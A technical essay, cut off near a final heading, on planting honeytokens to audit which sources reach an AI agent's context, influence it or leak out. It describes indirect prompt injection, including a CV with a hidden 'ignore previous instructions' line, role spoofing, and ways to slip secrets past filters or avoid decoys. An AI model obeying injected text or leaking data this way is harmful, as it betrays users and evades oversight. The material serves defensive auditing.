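# Honeytoken methods for auditing information flow inside AI agent systems

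## What honeytokens are and what they can show about an agent

A honeytoken, also commonly called a canary, is data with no legitimate use that its owner plants and monitors. It can be a fake customer record, a decoy file, a login to an account nobody needs, or a sentence containing an odd string of characters. Because nobody has a reason to use it or pass it on, if it later appears somewhere, that is evidence of how it got there. Security teams have planted honeytokens since the early 2000s, mostly to catch intruders and prying employees.

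An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools to search, open files, read mail or run code. One task can bring together text from a dozen places, some written by the agent's owner and some by strangers, and the agent may act on any of it. Whoever runs such a system will want to know where its material comes from, which material changes what the agent does, and what information leaves the system. Honeytokens (tokens, for short) are unique strings that an auditor plants in those places, and they offer a fairly easy way to find out. If a token turns up in an outgoing email, it must have come from wherever the auditor planted it, but that alone does not prove anything larger, such as that the planted text caused the email.

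### From the canary trap to the honeytoken

The oldest form of the idea is a trap for people who leak. Each recipient of a secret document gets a slightly different version, so the owner can tell whose copy got out. MI5, the British security service, called this the barium meal test, and the novelist Tom Clancy gave it its usual name, the canary trap, in *Patriot Games* (1987). In the novel, each summary paragraph of a report has six versions and each numbered copy combines them differently, so a reporter who quotes two or three paragraphs word for word reveals which copy he saw.

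A recent Canadian case shows that markings can identify which copy of a document leaked without revealing who leaked it. Political parties in Alberta receive copies of the province's list of 2.9 million electors. According to Elections Alberta's *Unauthorized Use of List of Electors* (2026), the office adds features to every copy that identify its recipient; Elections Alberta's *Message to Albertans from the Chief Electoral Officer* (2026) mentions "seeded names" in one party's copy. In April 2026, a group called the Centurion Project was found to be using the list without any right to it, and the markings identified the source as the copy that the Republican Party of Alberta had received. To find out who had handed over the list and how many people had passed it on, the office needed a court order requiring both organisations to name everyone to whom they had given it.

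Relaying a marked text can make it useless for identifying a leaker. In 2008 Elon Musk reportedly sent each Tesla employee a slightly different version of an email to find a leaker. The company's general counsel then forwarded his own version to the staff, so everyone had a copy that would identify him as the source. Agents relay text all the time, so the same problem arises when auditing them.

The word "honeytoken" dates from 21 February 2003. On an intrusion-detection mailing list, Augusto Paes de Barros asked why decoys had to be whole computers, the "honeypots" that defenders set up for attackers to break into. He suggested planting information that should never flow over the network, so that seeing it there would mean something was wrong. Replying the same day, Spitzner (2003), in *Protocol Anomaly Detection IDS*, proposed writing a document titled "payroll", filling it with fluff,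 giving it a meaningless tracking number such as 14A8478bG98734T90AAZ, and setting a network sensor to look for that number. The number has to be unusual enough not to turn up by chance.

Lance Spitzner, a honeypot specialist, developed the idea that July in an article on the security company Symantec's site (2003). He did not think the practice was new, since map publishers had long drawn nonexistent towns to catch competitors who copied their maps. His main example is a hospital database with perhaps millions of records and hundreds of authorised users, where rules for who may look at what are very hard to write. The hospital adds a record for a fictitious patient called John F. Kennedy. Because no employee needs that record to treat a patient, anyone who opens it is probably browsing.

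Another example in the Symantec article is closer to an agent audit. A company suspects that somebody is reading its executives' mail, so it plants a fake message in each executive's mailbox with a unique login to a decoy finance server. When someone tries one of the logins, the company learns which mailbox that person read. Spitzner wrote that a hit may only indicate unauthorised behaviour and that the employee behind it may simply be confused, so the company needs other tools to determine intent.

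Most honeytokens today send alerts automatically. Zeltser's *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* describes cloud-service keys that alert their owner when someone tries to use them, Word and PDF files that send an alert when opened, and hostnames that trigger one when a program looks them up. Planted web addresses produce the most false alarms, because people click on links and automatic indexers fetch whatever they find.

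For documents, the alert depends on a callback, a hidden network request that the file makes when someone opens it. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) points out that callbacks fail when an intermediate service strips out macros and other active content, as typically happens when documents are converted to plain text for a language model. A decoy key still works, since its alert comes when someone tries the key. But to find out whether an agent has merely read something, the auditor has to search for the text itself, as with Spitzner's tracking number.

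### How an agent's context comes together

The running example is an office assistant that reads its user's mail, a shared company wiki and web pages. It keeps notes in memory between sessions, can delegate tasks to a second agent that books travel, and can send email. The user asks it to find out what a client in Lisbon wants and reply with a meeting date.

The model inside the assistant has no standing view of the mailbox or the wiki. At each step it works from its context, which is all the text that the surrounding program supplies for the next output. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this goes in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and an office assistant could use the same loop:

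1. The program builds a list of items: a system message, descriptions of the available tools, the developer's instructions, some facts about the local environment, and the user's request.
2. The model reads the list and produces either a final answer or a request to call a tool, such as a mailbox search for "Lisbon".
3. The program carries out the call and adds both the request and the result to the list.
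4. The program sends the longer list back to the model. The loop repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a message for the user.

Three of these places may contain text that originated elsewhere. A wiki page enters the list as a search result. A memory note comes from an earlier session, when the assistant may have based it on a web page. The travel agent's reply draws on sources the assistant never saw. Each of the three is a source in the auditor's sense (a place from which content can enter the context).

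Until it is compacted, the list only grows, so a token that arrives in step three of a conversation is still there in step ninety and can take effect then. Codex compacts the list when it gets too long, replacing it with a shorter one that represents the conversation so far. According to Bolin, an early implementation used a written summary, and the current one includes an encrypted item that preserves the model's understanding of the earlier conversation. Compaction can therefore remove a planted string but keep the substance of the passage around it in a form that no text search will find.

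An item's label does not necessarily show who wrote its text. In Codex, every item in the initial list has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority), but the role only identifies a slot in the list. The "user" role covers the person's typed request, instructions collected from several other places, and a description of the working directory. In the office assistant, a result labelled "mail search" might contain a stranger's message that quotes a colleague who had pasted in half a wiki page.

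An agent's closing message to the user is often only a small part of its output. A coding agent's main output is the files it edits. The office assistant sends mail, writes to its memory, passes requests to the travel agent and fetches web addresses. All of these are sinks, places where an agent's output has an effect or where someone can read it. Fetching a page counts because the assistant can put data into the address it requests, and the site's owner will see it.

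### Indirect prompt injection and the missing record of origin

In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview, and the system does. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece, which the centre published in December 2025.

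The title refers to an older attack, in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this attack completely by passing the visitor's text to the database separately from the commands, so that the database never runs it. Language models have no such separation. A model takes in its whole context as one sequence of tokens (fragments of text, unrelated to honeytokens) and predicts the next one. David C concludes that there is no inherent line between data and instructions for a defence to enforce, and that the weakness may never go away entirely.

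Developers put markers around each item to tell the model which parts are the user's words and which came from a tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) tested how much these markers help by wrapping passages written in the style of a user in the markers for tool output, then measuring how strongly models registered them as the user's words. If the markers had determined how models read the text, the score would have been near 0%, but it was between 76% and 88%. Similarly, text in the style of a model's private reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with correct markers, 83% with none, and 85% inside markers that assigned it to the user.

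*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) gives structure more weight. Its experiments indicate that models use both the content of a passage and its formatting to track who said what, and that attacks that fake both are highly effective. In a toy setting, training a model to ignore faked content left it open to faked structure. The two papers differ on how much markers matter, but for an auditor both imply that the author of a web page can imitate the cues a model relies on.

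Asking the agent where it read something is therefore weak evidence, because the agent predicts its answer from the same undivided text. The answer may well be right, and it can be a useful lead. A token avoids this problem by marking the content itself with its origin. The auditor records which string went where and when in a protected list, the token registry, and the string identifies the same origin whatever markers or prose surround it.

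### Measuring one's own system

A classic honeytoken is data that nobody should touch, but this assumption doesn't hold for most of an agent audit. The office assistant is supposed to read the mailbox, so if a honeytoken from the mailbox appears in its context, the search tool has worked. The assistant may legitimately read the string, though no task requires acting on it or repeating it. The auditor therefore has to treat a hit as a measurement and compare it with what they would expect from the system's design.

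Advice on using honeytokens to catch intruders can be wrong for auditing an agent. Zeltser recommends, among other decoys, listing a fake tool server in an agent's configuration file, and he tells readers to disable the entry for their own agent so that it does not set off the alarm. An auditor needs that entry enabled, because the agent's own visits are the data.

The second attitude has a good precedent in privacy research. *ContextLeak* (2025) audits methods that let a model learn from sensitive examples in its context while limiting what its answers reveal about them. The auditors insert a canary into one entry of the sensitive dataset and test whether they can detect it from the model's outputs. The test involves no intruder, and the dataset's owner could run it. The paper uses three kinds of canary: random hexadecimal characters, strings of rare words, and false facts such as "The sun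 rises from the west". The choice matters a good deal for agents because a random string is easy to recognise but gives the model nothing to act on, whereas a false statement can change an answer.

One part of the work still follows the older logic. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (3 December 2026) combines honeytokens with hooks into the model's inference (the process that generates its output) to detect and stop agents that exceed their scope or escape their sandboxes, the closed environments in which they run. The agent is like Spitzner's hospital employee, an insider with access to more than the job requires.

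### Four claims and the evidence for each

An audit can test four claims about an agent: reach, influence, outflow and out-of-scope access. Influence and outflow both depend on reach, because content has to enter the agent's context before it can change an action or leave from there. Reach is the easiest of these three to establish, followed by influence and then outflow. Out-of-scope access is separate from them.

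**Reach** is the share of tokens planted in a source that arrive in the model's context. If an auditor plants twenty tokens in the wiki, runs a set of tasks, and finds twelve of them in the contexts, the wiki's reach for those tasks is 60%. Measuring reach requires a complete log of the text sent to the model at every step. David C suggests logging the model's full input and output, along with tool use, as a general security measure, and auditors can use the same log to measure reach. A record of tool calls alone is not enough, because a program may fetch a long page and shorten it before the model receives it. The result applies only to the tasks that were run, since an assistant that never opens the wiki when arranging meetings may read half of it when someone asks about expenses.

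**Influence** is a change in the agent's behavior caused by content from a given source. Finding a token in the context does not establish influence. Suppose a web page contains a hidden instruction to email the Lisbon client, and the user has asked for the same thing. If the assistant sends the email, the hidden instruction may not have caused it. *AgentSentry* (2026) points out that, for agents in general, the same action can be a proper continuation of the user's request or a result of outside content, so inspecting the content cannot settle which it was.

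Reading the transcript more closely does not help much either. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that receives a message with a hidden demand for a full refund, looks up the order, decides to refund, and issues the money. Blaming the step that issued the refund is a mistake, since it only carried out an earlier decision. On Who&When, a benchmark for identifying the responsible step, the best accuracy is about 14%. The paper proposes intervening on a step to see whether the outcome changes. In a token audit, this becomes a comparison run, which repeats the task with one piece of content removed or replaced and everything else held fixed.

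Relayed text makes it harder to say which source influenced an assistant, as when it acts on a memory note that it copied from a web page last week. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) adopts the rule that a passage is not the origin if it merely repeats or relays something established elsewhere. That seems the right convention for an auditor who wants to know what to fix. However, the paper applies the rule by having a model judge the visible record, and it uses "causal source" as a working label, not as a finding about what happened inside the acting model. Such judgements can suggest which comparison to run.

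An unchanged output is only weak evidence that the content had no influence. If the wiki and an email both give the office's closing time, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, even though the assistant relied on one or both. The effect may also be outside the output that the auditor compared, such as in a memory note that the assistant will use next week. Or the planted content may be irrelevant to the task, as a false rule about parking would be to a reply about meeting dates. Models also vary from one run to the next, so a single pair of runs is weak evidence for or against influence.

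**Outflow** is the movement of content from the context to a sink or a party that should not have it. If a random string from the wiki appears in a message to an outsider, that is close to conclusive evidence of outflow, but it does not show the cause, which may involve a different source. For example, a hidden instruction on a web page might lead the assistant to send out a wiki record. The token in the record traces the leak, but testing whether the web page caused it requires a comparison run without the page.

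Outflow is the hardest to rule out, because the auditor has to watch every sink, including some that belong to other people, and the content can change form on the way. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) studied agents that hold passwords and keys in the same context as untrusted text. They list encodings, paraphrase, look-alike characters and slow leaks of one character per turn among the ways to get past a text filter. In their tests on attack prompts, a plain search for the secret string scored 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of leaks from normal outputs.

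An agent may also leak the real thing and leave the token alone. Chauhan and Revankar give a simple formula for this. If the context holds m real credentials and k tokens, an attacker who cannot tell them apart picks one at random, and the detector misses a leaked token with probability β, then the chance of detection is

k / (m + k) × (1 − β).

With one real key, three tokens and a miss rate of 10%, the chance that a leak raises an alarm is 67.5%, so about one leak in three would raise no alarm even under these favourable assumptions. If some cue in the context identifies the real key, the attacker can avoid the tokens, and the chance of an alarm falls towards zero.

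**Out-of-scope access** occurs when an agent reads a place that its task gives it no reason to read. The evidence comes from the place itself, such as an alert when a program opens a decoy file. The context log can miss this access, because an agent that runs code can copy a whole folder without any of its text passing through the model. High reach from the mailbox involves no out-of-scope access if the task called for reading mail. To judge whether a reading was out of scope, the auditor needs a written account of each task's scope before the test. Spitzner's caution about the confused employee also applies here, because a search tool that indexes the entire wiki will open the decoy file and trigger the same alert without any decision by the model.

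For all four claims, a lack of alerts or log matches may mean that the detection was broken. The auditor should rule this out first with a positive control, which means triggering the token deliberately and harmlessly to check that the alert or log search still works.

### Tokens for the office assistant

The table lists the assistant's sources and sinks, with a question and a suitable token for each. The payroll folder is a part of the wiki that the assistant can open but does not need for any of its tasks.

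| Place | Source or sink | Question | Kind of token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Source | Reach | A random string in a test message, different for each folder |
| Shared wiki | Source | Influence | A harmless false fact that bears on the task |
| Web page | Source | Influence | A harmless hidden instruction |
| Memory | Both | Reach across sessions | A random string in a note from an earlier session |
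| Second agent | Both | Outflow | A decoy client number that travel bookings never need |
| Sent email | Sink | Outflow | A decoy record or login, unique to the place it came from |
| Payroll folder | Source | Out-of-scope access | A decoy file that alerts on opening |

It is better for the instruction on the web page to ask for something whose result does not appear in the instruction itself. If the hidden line tells the assistant to end its message with the capital of Mongolia, a reply that ends in "Ulaanbaatar" comes from an assistant that followed the instruction, and a reply that only quotes the line will not contain the name. If the line instead tells the assistant to write "blue heron", a search for that phrase will also find replies from an assistant that ignored the instruction but quoted it in a warning to its user.

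The wiki's false fact has to be relevant to the answer and harmless if someone believes it. In a test copy of the wiki, the auditor could add a made-up rule that visitors sign in on the fourth floor, then ask the assistant to send the Lisbon client directions. If the directions mention the fourth floor and a comparison run without the rule sends the client to the ground floor, the auditor has some evidence that the rule influenced the assistant, which repeated runs can strengthen. With a random string in the same place, the auditor could tell that the page reached the assistant, but not whether the assistant used it.

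## Designing a token

The auditor first chooses the token's form, because the form limits which of the four claims the auditor can test with it. The auditor then decides on the token's length, its wording and how closely it should resemble the real material around it.

### Six forms and what each can test

All six forms in the table can measure reach because each is text the auditor can search for in the context log. They differ on the other three claims.

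| Form | Influence | Outflow | Out-of-scope access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | No | Yes, if the copy is exact | Only if the text enters the context |
| Fake credential | Only if the agent tries it | Yes, including use on outside machines | Yes, when the agent tries it |
| Fake record | If the task could draw on it | Yes | Yes, if the database logs who opens it |
| Unique web address | Only if the agent visits it | Yes, if a recipient visits it | Yes, when the agent visits it |
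| Distinctive fact | Yes, with a comparison run | Yes, even after paraphrase | Only if the text enters the context |
| Harmless instruction | Yes, with a comparison run | Poorly | Only if the text enters the context |

A fake credential can alert the auditor to activity on a machine the auditor doesn't control. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, honeypot operator hrbrmstr (2026) describes leaving decoy Amazon cloud keys on a small group of honeypots. Over six days, a thief took 53 of them and tried them on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds of each theft. One attempt came from a machine that had never contacted the honeypots, but the key linked it to the theft.

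A decoy key triggers an alert only when someone tries to use it. According to *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, alerts for one common type of decoy Amazon key take 2 to 30 minutes. A short agent task may be over by then, so using a different key for each run helps trace the alert to the right run.

Facts and instructions both test influence, but an instruction tests whether the agent obeys what it reads, while a fact tests whether the agent relies on it as information. An assistant that refuses every hidden command may still believe whatever is written about visitors in the wiki, so passing one test is little evidence that it would pass the other.

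An auditor can also combine token forms. If a wiki page contains both a false fact and a random string, and the fact has no effect, the string shows whether the page reached the context. An odd string may lead the model to discount the whole page, so I would put the string on a duplicate page in some runs and compare the results.

### Seven properties of a decoy

The usual checklist for decoys comes from research on employees who steal files. *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents* (Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues, 2009) presents a system that generates fake tax forms, receipts and similar documents, and proposes seven properties a decoy should have. Most apply to agents in some form, but two assume that the thief and the legitimate user are different people.

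**Believability** is defined by an experiment in which a reader gets one decoy and one authentic document and has to pick the authentic one, using only the documents. With a perfect decoy, the reader is right half the time. An auditor can run the same experiment on a model. If the model picks correctly in 27 or more of 40 pairs, which would happen by luck about 2% of the time, something is revealing which documents are decoys.

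Believability matters less for claims about reach than for claims about influence. Bowen and colleagues point out that a thief may have to open a document to judge it, and opening it can be enough to catch him. Likewise, a model cannot judge a page until the page is in its context, which already counts as reach. But a model that recognises the visitor rule as a plant may ignore it, so the rule may have no influence even though the model has read it.

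**Enticing.** An enticing decoy is one that the adversary chooses as often as the documents he wants. Bowen and colleagues tested their decoys' appeal and their alerts by posting login details for some decoy machines on web forums. The machines held files with names like "stolen passwords" and "credit card". In the first week, 20 people logged in, almost all of them looked at a decoy among their first few files, and five set off an alarm. An unknown share of the visitors were merely curious, and agents may not choose files the way people do.

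How **conspicuous** a decoy is to a person depends on how many actions it takes to bring it into view, with zero for a file on the desktop. For an agent, it depends on the number of tool calls or the decoy's rank in search results. Bowen and colleagues suggest counting how often decoys appear in the top ten results for a topic, which works equally well for an agent's search tool. An auditor measuring reach should not try to improve the rank. If the token page ranks first because the auditor filled it with search terms, the result is weak evidence about ordinary wiki pages.

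**Detectability** is the probability that using the decoy raises an alert, ideally 1. The Columbia University system combined several signals because any one can fail. Its hidden callbacks worked well on Windows but less well on Macs and Linux, where the default PDF reader did not run the necessary script. The system also put markers in document metadata and comments, which most viewers ignore. A program that extracts text for a model may well drop them too, so a token for an agent belongs in the visible text.

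Decoys should be **variable** enough that someone who has seen every earlier one still can't recognise the next. If the same sentence appears in 100 decoys, one search finds them all. Auditors tend to make this mistake because a shared prefix such as "CANARY-" makes their own searches easier.

A token should be **non-interfering**, meaning that legitimate users succeed at their normal work as often as they did without it. An auditor can check this by comparing the agent's success rates on ordinary tasks with and without the tokens. A false fact interferes whenever it works, because the assistant has then given someone wrong directions, so it should stay in a test copy. Fake credentials can also interfere if the agent tries to use them. Chauhan and Revankar avoid this by keeping the real credentials in a separate store that the tools read directly and putting the decoys only in the text that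 the model sees.

A decoy should be **differentiable**, meaning that the legitimate user can always tell it from a real document but a thief cannot. An agent audit can't meet this requirement because the assistant is both the legitimate user and the subject of the test, so any mark that lets it avoid the decoy also spoils the measurement. Staff still need to know which wiki page is fake, so they must record this in the token registry or somewhere else that the assistant cannot read.

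### Where the properties conflict

Bowen and colleagues noticed that the more believable and enticing a decoy is, the more likely a legitimate user is to mistake it for the real thing. In an audit, enticing content can also change the behaviour being measured.

The clearest evidence that planted content can change an agent's behavior comes from people who want it to. Tracebit, a security company that sells decoys, tested nine kinds of deceptive content on attacking agents built on seven models, including false leads and recovery tasks designed to waste an attacker's time (*Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, October 2026). Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, reports that such decoys and dead ends cut the attackers' success by up to 91% and made a successful attack 23 times as expensive. An auditor whose token accidentally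 changed an agent's behavior by even a small fraction of that would be measuring the effect of the bait.

Attacking agents also seem to find decoys readily. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* (November 2026) describes 59 runs of an attack framework called ARTEX in Amazon's cloud. Every run touched a canary, most within five minutes. But an attacker looks for credentials, unlike an assistant arranging a meeting. If the assistant opens a file called "master-passwords" in the payroll folder, the auditor learns that it opens files with that name, which may be a poor measure of how often it enters folders it doesn't need.

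*Honeypots for AI Agents* proposes fake credentials as tripwires for a misbehaving agent. An attractive name is fine for a tripwire, but to estimate how often an agent strays, it is better to name the decoy like the items around it. The aim is for the agent to open the decoy as often as the others.

Attractive bait also gives a suspicious reader more reason to check it. Gans (2026), in *Calibrated Bait*, analyses an intruder who finds a key that may be real or a decoy. A simple version of the argument goes as follows. Let p be the probability that the key is real, G the intruder's gain from using a real key, and C the cost of using a decoy. Knowing the truth in advance is worth

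min(pG, (1 − p)C).

The first term rises with p and the second falls, so checking is most valuable where they are equal, which is also where the intruder is indifferent between using the key and leaving it alone. In Gans's model, a defender who cares enough about detection wants the intruder to be just willing to act, and so ends up at this same point. He also shows that making checking easier can, in some cases, reduce the number of decoys that intruders trigger without reducing attacks on real keys. In those cases, fewer alerts would not indicate greater safety. This applies mainly to tokens meant to catch a hostile agent or an attacker controlling one, because an office assistant with no interest in avoiding detection has no incentive to check.

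Bland tokens have the opposite problem, since compaction will probably drop an unexplained string. Making the string look worth keeping, for example by calling it a meeting reference, also gives the assistant a good reason to put it in its reply, so finding it there no longer shows improper outflow. I think using two tokens is better, with a bland string to measure what arrives before compaction and a relevant fact to see what survives it.

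### How long a random string should be

A random string has to be long enough that it does not turn up by chance. If an auditor has N tokens, each L characters long and drawn from an alphabet of A symbols, and searches random text with P possible starting positions, the expected number of accidental matches is

N × P / A^L.

Take 1,000 tokens made of upper-case letters, lower-case letters and digits (62 symbols), and a search that covers 10^12 positions a day. There are about 2.18 × 10^14 possible strings of eight characters, so the auditor should expect 10^15 / (2.18 × 10^14), or about 4.6 accidental matches every day. The number falls quickly as the tokens get longer:

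| Length | Expected accidental matches per day | Roughly one every |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.6 | 5 hours |
| 10 | 0.0012 | 2 years |
| 12 | 3 × 10^-7 | 9,000 years |
| 16 | 2 × 10^-14 | 130 billion years |

These figures assume that the searched text is random, which ordinary prose is not. A string like "q7Rz2LmX" almost never occurs in English, so even an eight-character random token would rarely match by accident in a log of emails and wiki pages. A token made of dictionary words can appear by chance far more often than the formula predicts.

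Encoded files are the main exception. Email systems turn attachments into long runs of letters, digits and a couple of other symbols, and for a photograph or a compressed file the result is close to random. A 3-megabyte photograph gives about 4 million positions, so 250,000 such photographs would account for the whole 10^12. The auditor can avoid most of this by decoding attachments before searching them, which is worth doing anyway because a plain search of the encoded text would miss a token inside the file.

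The alphabet also matters. Hexadecimal tokens use only 16 symbols, and system logs are full of hexadecimal identifiers. With the same 1,000 tokens and 10^12 positions of random hexadecimal text, 16-character tokens would still match by accident about once every 50 years, which most auditors could accept. Mixed-case tokens can be missed because some programs convert text to lower case, and a case-sensitive search then fails.

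Programs that prepare documents for search often cut them into passages, and longer tokens are more likely to be split by a cut. If the passages are C characters long and a token of L characters is equally likely to fall anywhere, the probability of a split is (L − 1)/C. With passages of 1,000 characters, that is 0.7% for an eight-character token, 1.5% for 16 characters, and about 20% for a distinctive sentence of 200. Going from eight characters to 16 raises the chance of a split by less than one percentage point and practically eliminates accidental matches.

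An auditor can catch broken tokens by searching for fragments, but short fragments make accidental matches common again. A 16-character token contains nine different runs of eight characters, so accepting any of them would raise the expected number of accidental matches in the example to about 41 a day. Accepting only runs of 12 or more characters keeps the rate near one per million days.

### Honeywords and the meaning of flatness

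A unique string can still be an obvious decoy. The most precise treatment of this problem comes from work on passwords. Websites normally store passwords in scrambled form, but a thief who steals the file can often recover many of them by scrambling huge numbers of guesses and comparing the results. When the thief logs in with a recovered password, the login looks normal.

Juels and Rivest (2013), in *Honeywords*, proposed storing k possible passwords for each user, of which one is real and the other k − 1 are decoys, or honeywords. The thief recovers the whole list and has to choose. Logging in works like this:

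1. The site scrambles the password that someone has typed and looks for it in that user's list. If it is not there, the login fails.
2. If it is there, say in position 7, the site sends the user's number and the position to a separate, well-protected server called the honeychecker.
3. The honeychecker stores only the position of each user's real password. If the position is wrong, it raises an alarm.

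Juels and Rivest measure the quality of decoy passwords, or honeywords, with a game. An adversary sees a list of k passwords, only one of which is real, and either guesses which one it is or declines to guess. A method of generating honeywords is ε-flat if the best possible adversary who guesses wins with probability ε. An adversary can always guess at random, so ε is at least 1/k, and a method that achieves 1/k is perfectly flat. With the recommended k of 20, a thief who guesses from a perfectly flat list has a 5% chance of choosing the real password and a 95% chance of setting off the alarm.

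Their simplest generator makes decoys by randomly changing the last few characters of the real password. This works very well for a password that ends in random characters. But if a user chose "57*flavors", the decoys "57*flavrbn" and "57*flavctz" are unlikely to fool anyone, because the real password is recognizably the one a person chose.

One of the paper's other methods avoids this problem by having the system produce a list of k candidates and then pick one at random to be the real password. This is perfectly flat however strange the candidates look, since nothing in the list depends on which one the system picked. An auditor can use the same method wherever the organisation issues its own identifiers. If the organisation assigns client numbers at random, the auditor can reserve a few from the same supply, and nobody can recognise them from the digits alone.

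Chauhan and Revankar note that decoys made from a template can stand out by their prefix, checksum, length or apparent randomness. The surrounding text can also give a decoy away. Even a flawless fake client number can be identified if only the real client has a year of correspondence.

Honeywords should also be hard to enter by accident. Juels and Rivest suggest that when passwords end in three digits, the endings on one list should differ by multiples of 13. Then neither mistyping one digit nor swapping two neighbouring digits can turn the real password into a honeyword. A decoy client number should likewise not be one typing error away from a real one.

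*Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025) notes that no major authentication platform has adopted honeywords after more than a decade of research, and lists flatness, integration and reliability among the unsolved problems. An agent auditor's task is easier in one respect, because most of the tokens do not have to sit inside a live login system.

### Matching an organisation's style

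An auditor who cannot draw decoys from the same supply as the real items can imitate those items instead. *PHANTOM* (Weinberg, 2026) does this for eight types of credential file. Its generator fills every named field from a profile of the organisation, which includes the organisation's web domain, service names, database, cloud region and teams. For a fictional payments company with the domain payflow.io, a decoy Amazon key comes with the user name "payflow_payments_api_deploy", where a template might have used a generic administrator's name.

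Weinberg scores each token from 0 to 1 with a weighted sum:

B = 0.20 × format + 0.30 × fit with the organisation + 0.20 × statistical normality + 0.30 × human acceptance.

Statistical normality concerns the mix of random and readable values, since a real configuration file usually contains both. PHANTOM's tokens averaged 0.778 for this property and template tokens averaged 0.576. The scores for format were closer, at 0.876 for PHANTOM and 0.842 for templates, and almost all template tokens had acceptable formats. Of the three properties measured, the gap was largest for fit with the organisation, where PHANTOM averaged 0.705 and templates 0.396.

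I would not rely much on these numbers. The paper defines human acceptance as the fraction of expert evaluators who take the token for genuine, but no evaluators took part. It computes this component with a rule that gives 55% of its weight to fit with the organisation, so fit counts twice and has an effective weight in the total of 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.55, or about 0.47. The evaluation measures fit by looking for the organisation's names and penalising generic strings such as "example.com", and the generator is designed to insert those names and avoid such strings. The reported human acceptance, which rises from 6.2% to 100%, is only the share of tokens whose total score was at least 0.65.

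The format check has a similar weakness, because it uses the generator's own pattern. For Amazon keys, that pattern has 17 characters after the prefix "AKIA", but the identifiers Amazon issues have 16. Every decoy Amazon key is one character too long, and the evaluation counts them all as valid.

The three scanners that try to recognise the decoys are simulations too, and one of them again counts the organisation's names. The comparison covers 32 tokens per method, with no human judges and no AI agent. The idea is still reasonable, since a generic name among local ones is an obvious clue. An auditor who uses it should run the paired test from Bowen and colleagues, comparing the resulting tokens with real files from the same folder.

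### A specification for three tokens

These choices lead to three quite different tokens for the office assistant.

| | Mail reference | Visitor rule | Payroll login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Reach | Influence | Out-of-scope access |
| Place | A test message in each mail folder | Pages in a test copy of the wiki | A file in the payroll folder |
| Content | 16 random characters after "Ref" | "Visitors sign in at desk 47 on the fourth floor" | A user name and password in the office's usual format |
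| Detection | Search of the context log | Outgoing mail, with and without the rule | File-access log and an alert on any login attempt |

The auditor gives each source its own token. If the client folder and the travel folder shared a token, finding it in the context would not show which folder it came from. The token also should not name its source in readable form, as "wiki-0047" does, because the assistant can read it too.

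The visitor rule can also carry a code. If several wiki pages give directions, each can name a different desk number, and the number in the assistant's reply shows which page it used. The number survives paraphrase, and would survive translation if the assistant wrote to the Lisbon client in Portuguese. There are only 90 two-digit numbers, so if five pages are assigned numbers at random, there is about an 11% chance that at least two will match. The auditor has to check that the numbers are all different and that none belongs to a real desk.

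A keyed function can produce all of these codes. HMAC-SHA256, a standard one, combines a secret key with a label and gives 256 bits that look random to anyone without the key. The procedure is short:

1. Write a label for the token, such as "mail / clients / reach / December 2026 / 1", and enter it in the registry.
2. Compute HMAC-SHA256 of the label with the secret key.
3. For a mail reference, take the first 80 bits and write them as 16 characters from an alphabet of 32 lower-case letters and digits. For a desk number, convert the output to a number from 10 to 99. For the login, use it to fill in the random characters of a password in the office's format.
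4. If the result duplicates another token or a real value, change the last number in the label and repeat.

With an alphabet of 32 symbols, the 1,000 tokens and 10^12 daily positions from the earlier example would produce an accidental match about once in three million years. A search that ignores case will still find a token whose capitalization has changed.

Bowen and colleagues compare a good decoy system to encryption, where knowing the method does not help someone who lacks the key, and consider building one an open problem. Generating the tokens with a secret key solves it for the strings, but a clumsy page around a string can still reveal the decoy. The key also lets the auditor recreate every token from its label, so the registry does not have to contain the tokens. The key should be on a separate machine, like the honeychecker's list of positions. The search program needs the finished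 strings, so it should run there too. If the assistant can read the list of tokens, it could have copied a string from the list, and a match no longer shows that the string came from the place where the auditor planted it.

Before planting a token, the auditor should show that it is inert, meaning it does no harm if the agent or a person uses it. For the mail reference, this means searching existing mail and records for the string, then entering it into each of the assistant's tools to confirm that none treats it as a command or a valid booking. Because the visitor rule is false, the auditor should contain it by directing all of the test assistant's mail to an address the auditor controls and giving the live assistant no access to the test wiki.

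The payroll login needs the most care. The auditor creates an account with no permissions, logs in with it from a test machine, and tries to read a file, send a message and list other users. Every attempt should fail and the alert should arrive, so the test is also a positive control for the alert. The auditor should repeat the test whenever the office changes its default permissions, because a change that gives all accounts access to the shared wiki would give the decoy access too.

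## Planting tokens and measuring which sources reach the context

An audit starts with reach, since influence and outflow both depend on it. The procedure has six steps:

1. List every source the assistant can read, directly or through another agent. Configuration files and a month of tool logs give a first list, and staff may know of connections that neither shows.
2. Draw a random sample of items from each source, plant a different token in each, and enter it in the registry.
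3. Run tasks that resemble the assistant's real work, ideally a random sample of past requests.
4. Save the exact text that the program sends to the model at every step.
5. Search the saved text for each token. Count each token once, however many requests contain it.
6. For each source, divide the number of tokens found by the number planted.

Content passes through several stages on its way to the model, and the same count works at each of them. If N0 is the number of tokens planted and N1, N2 and so on up to Nn are the numbers still intact after each stage, then

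reach = Nn / N0 = (N1 / N0) × (N2 / N1) × … × (Nn / Nn−1).

Each factor is the survival rate of one stage, so a low factor tells the auditor where to look.

### Which record to search

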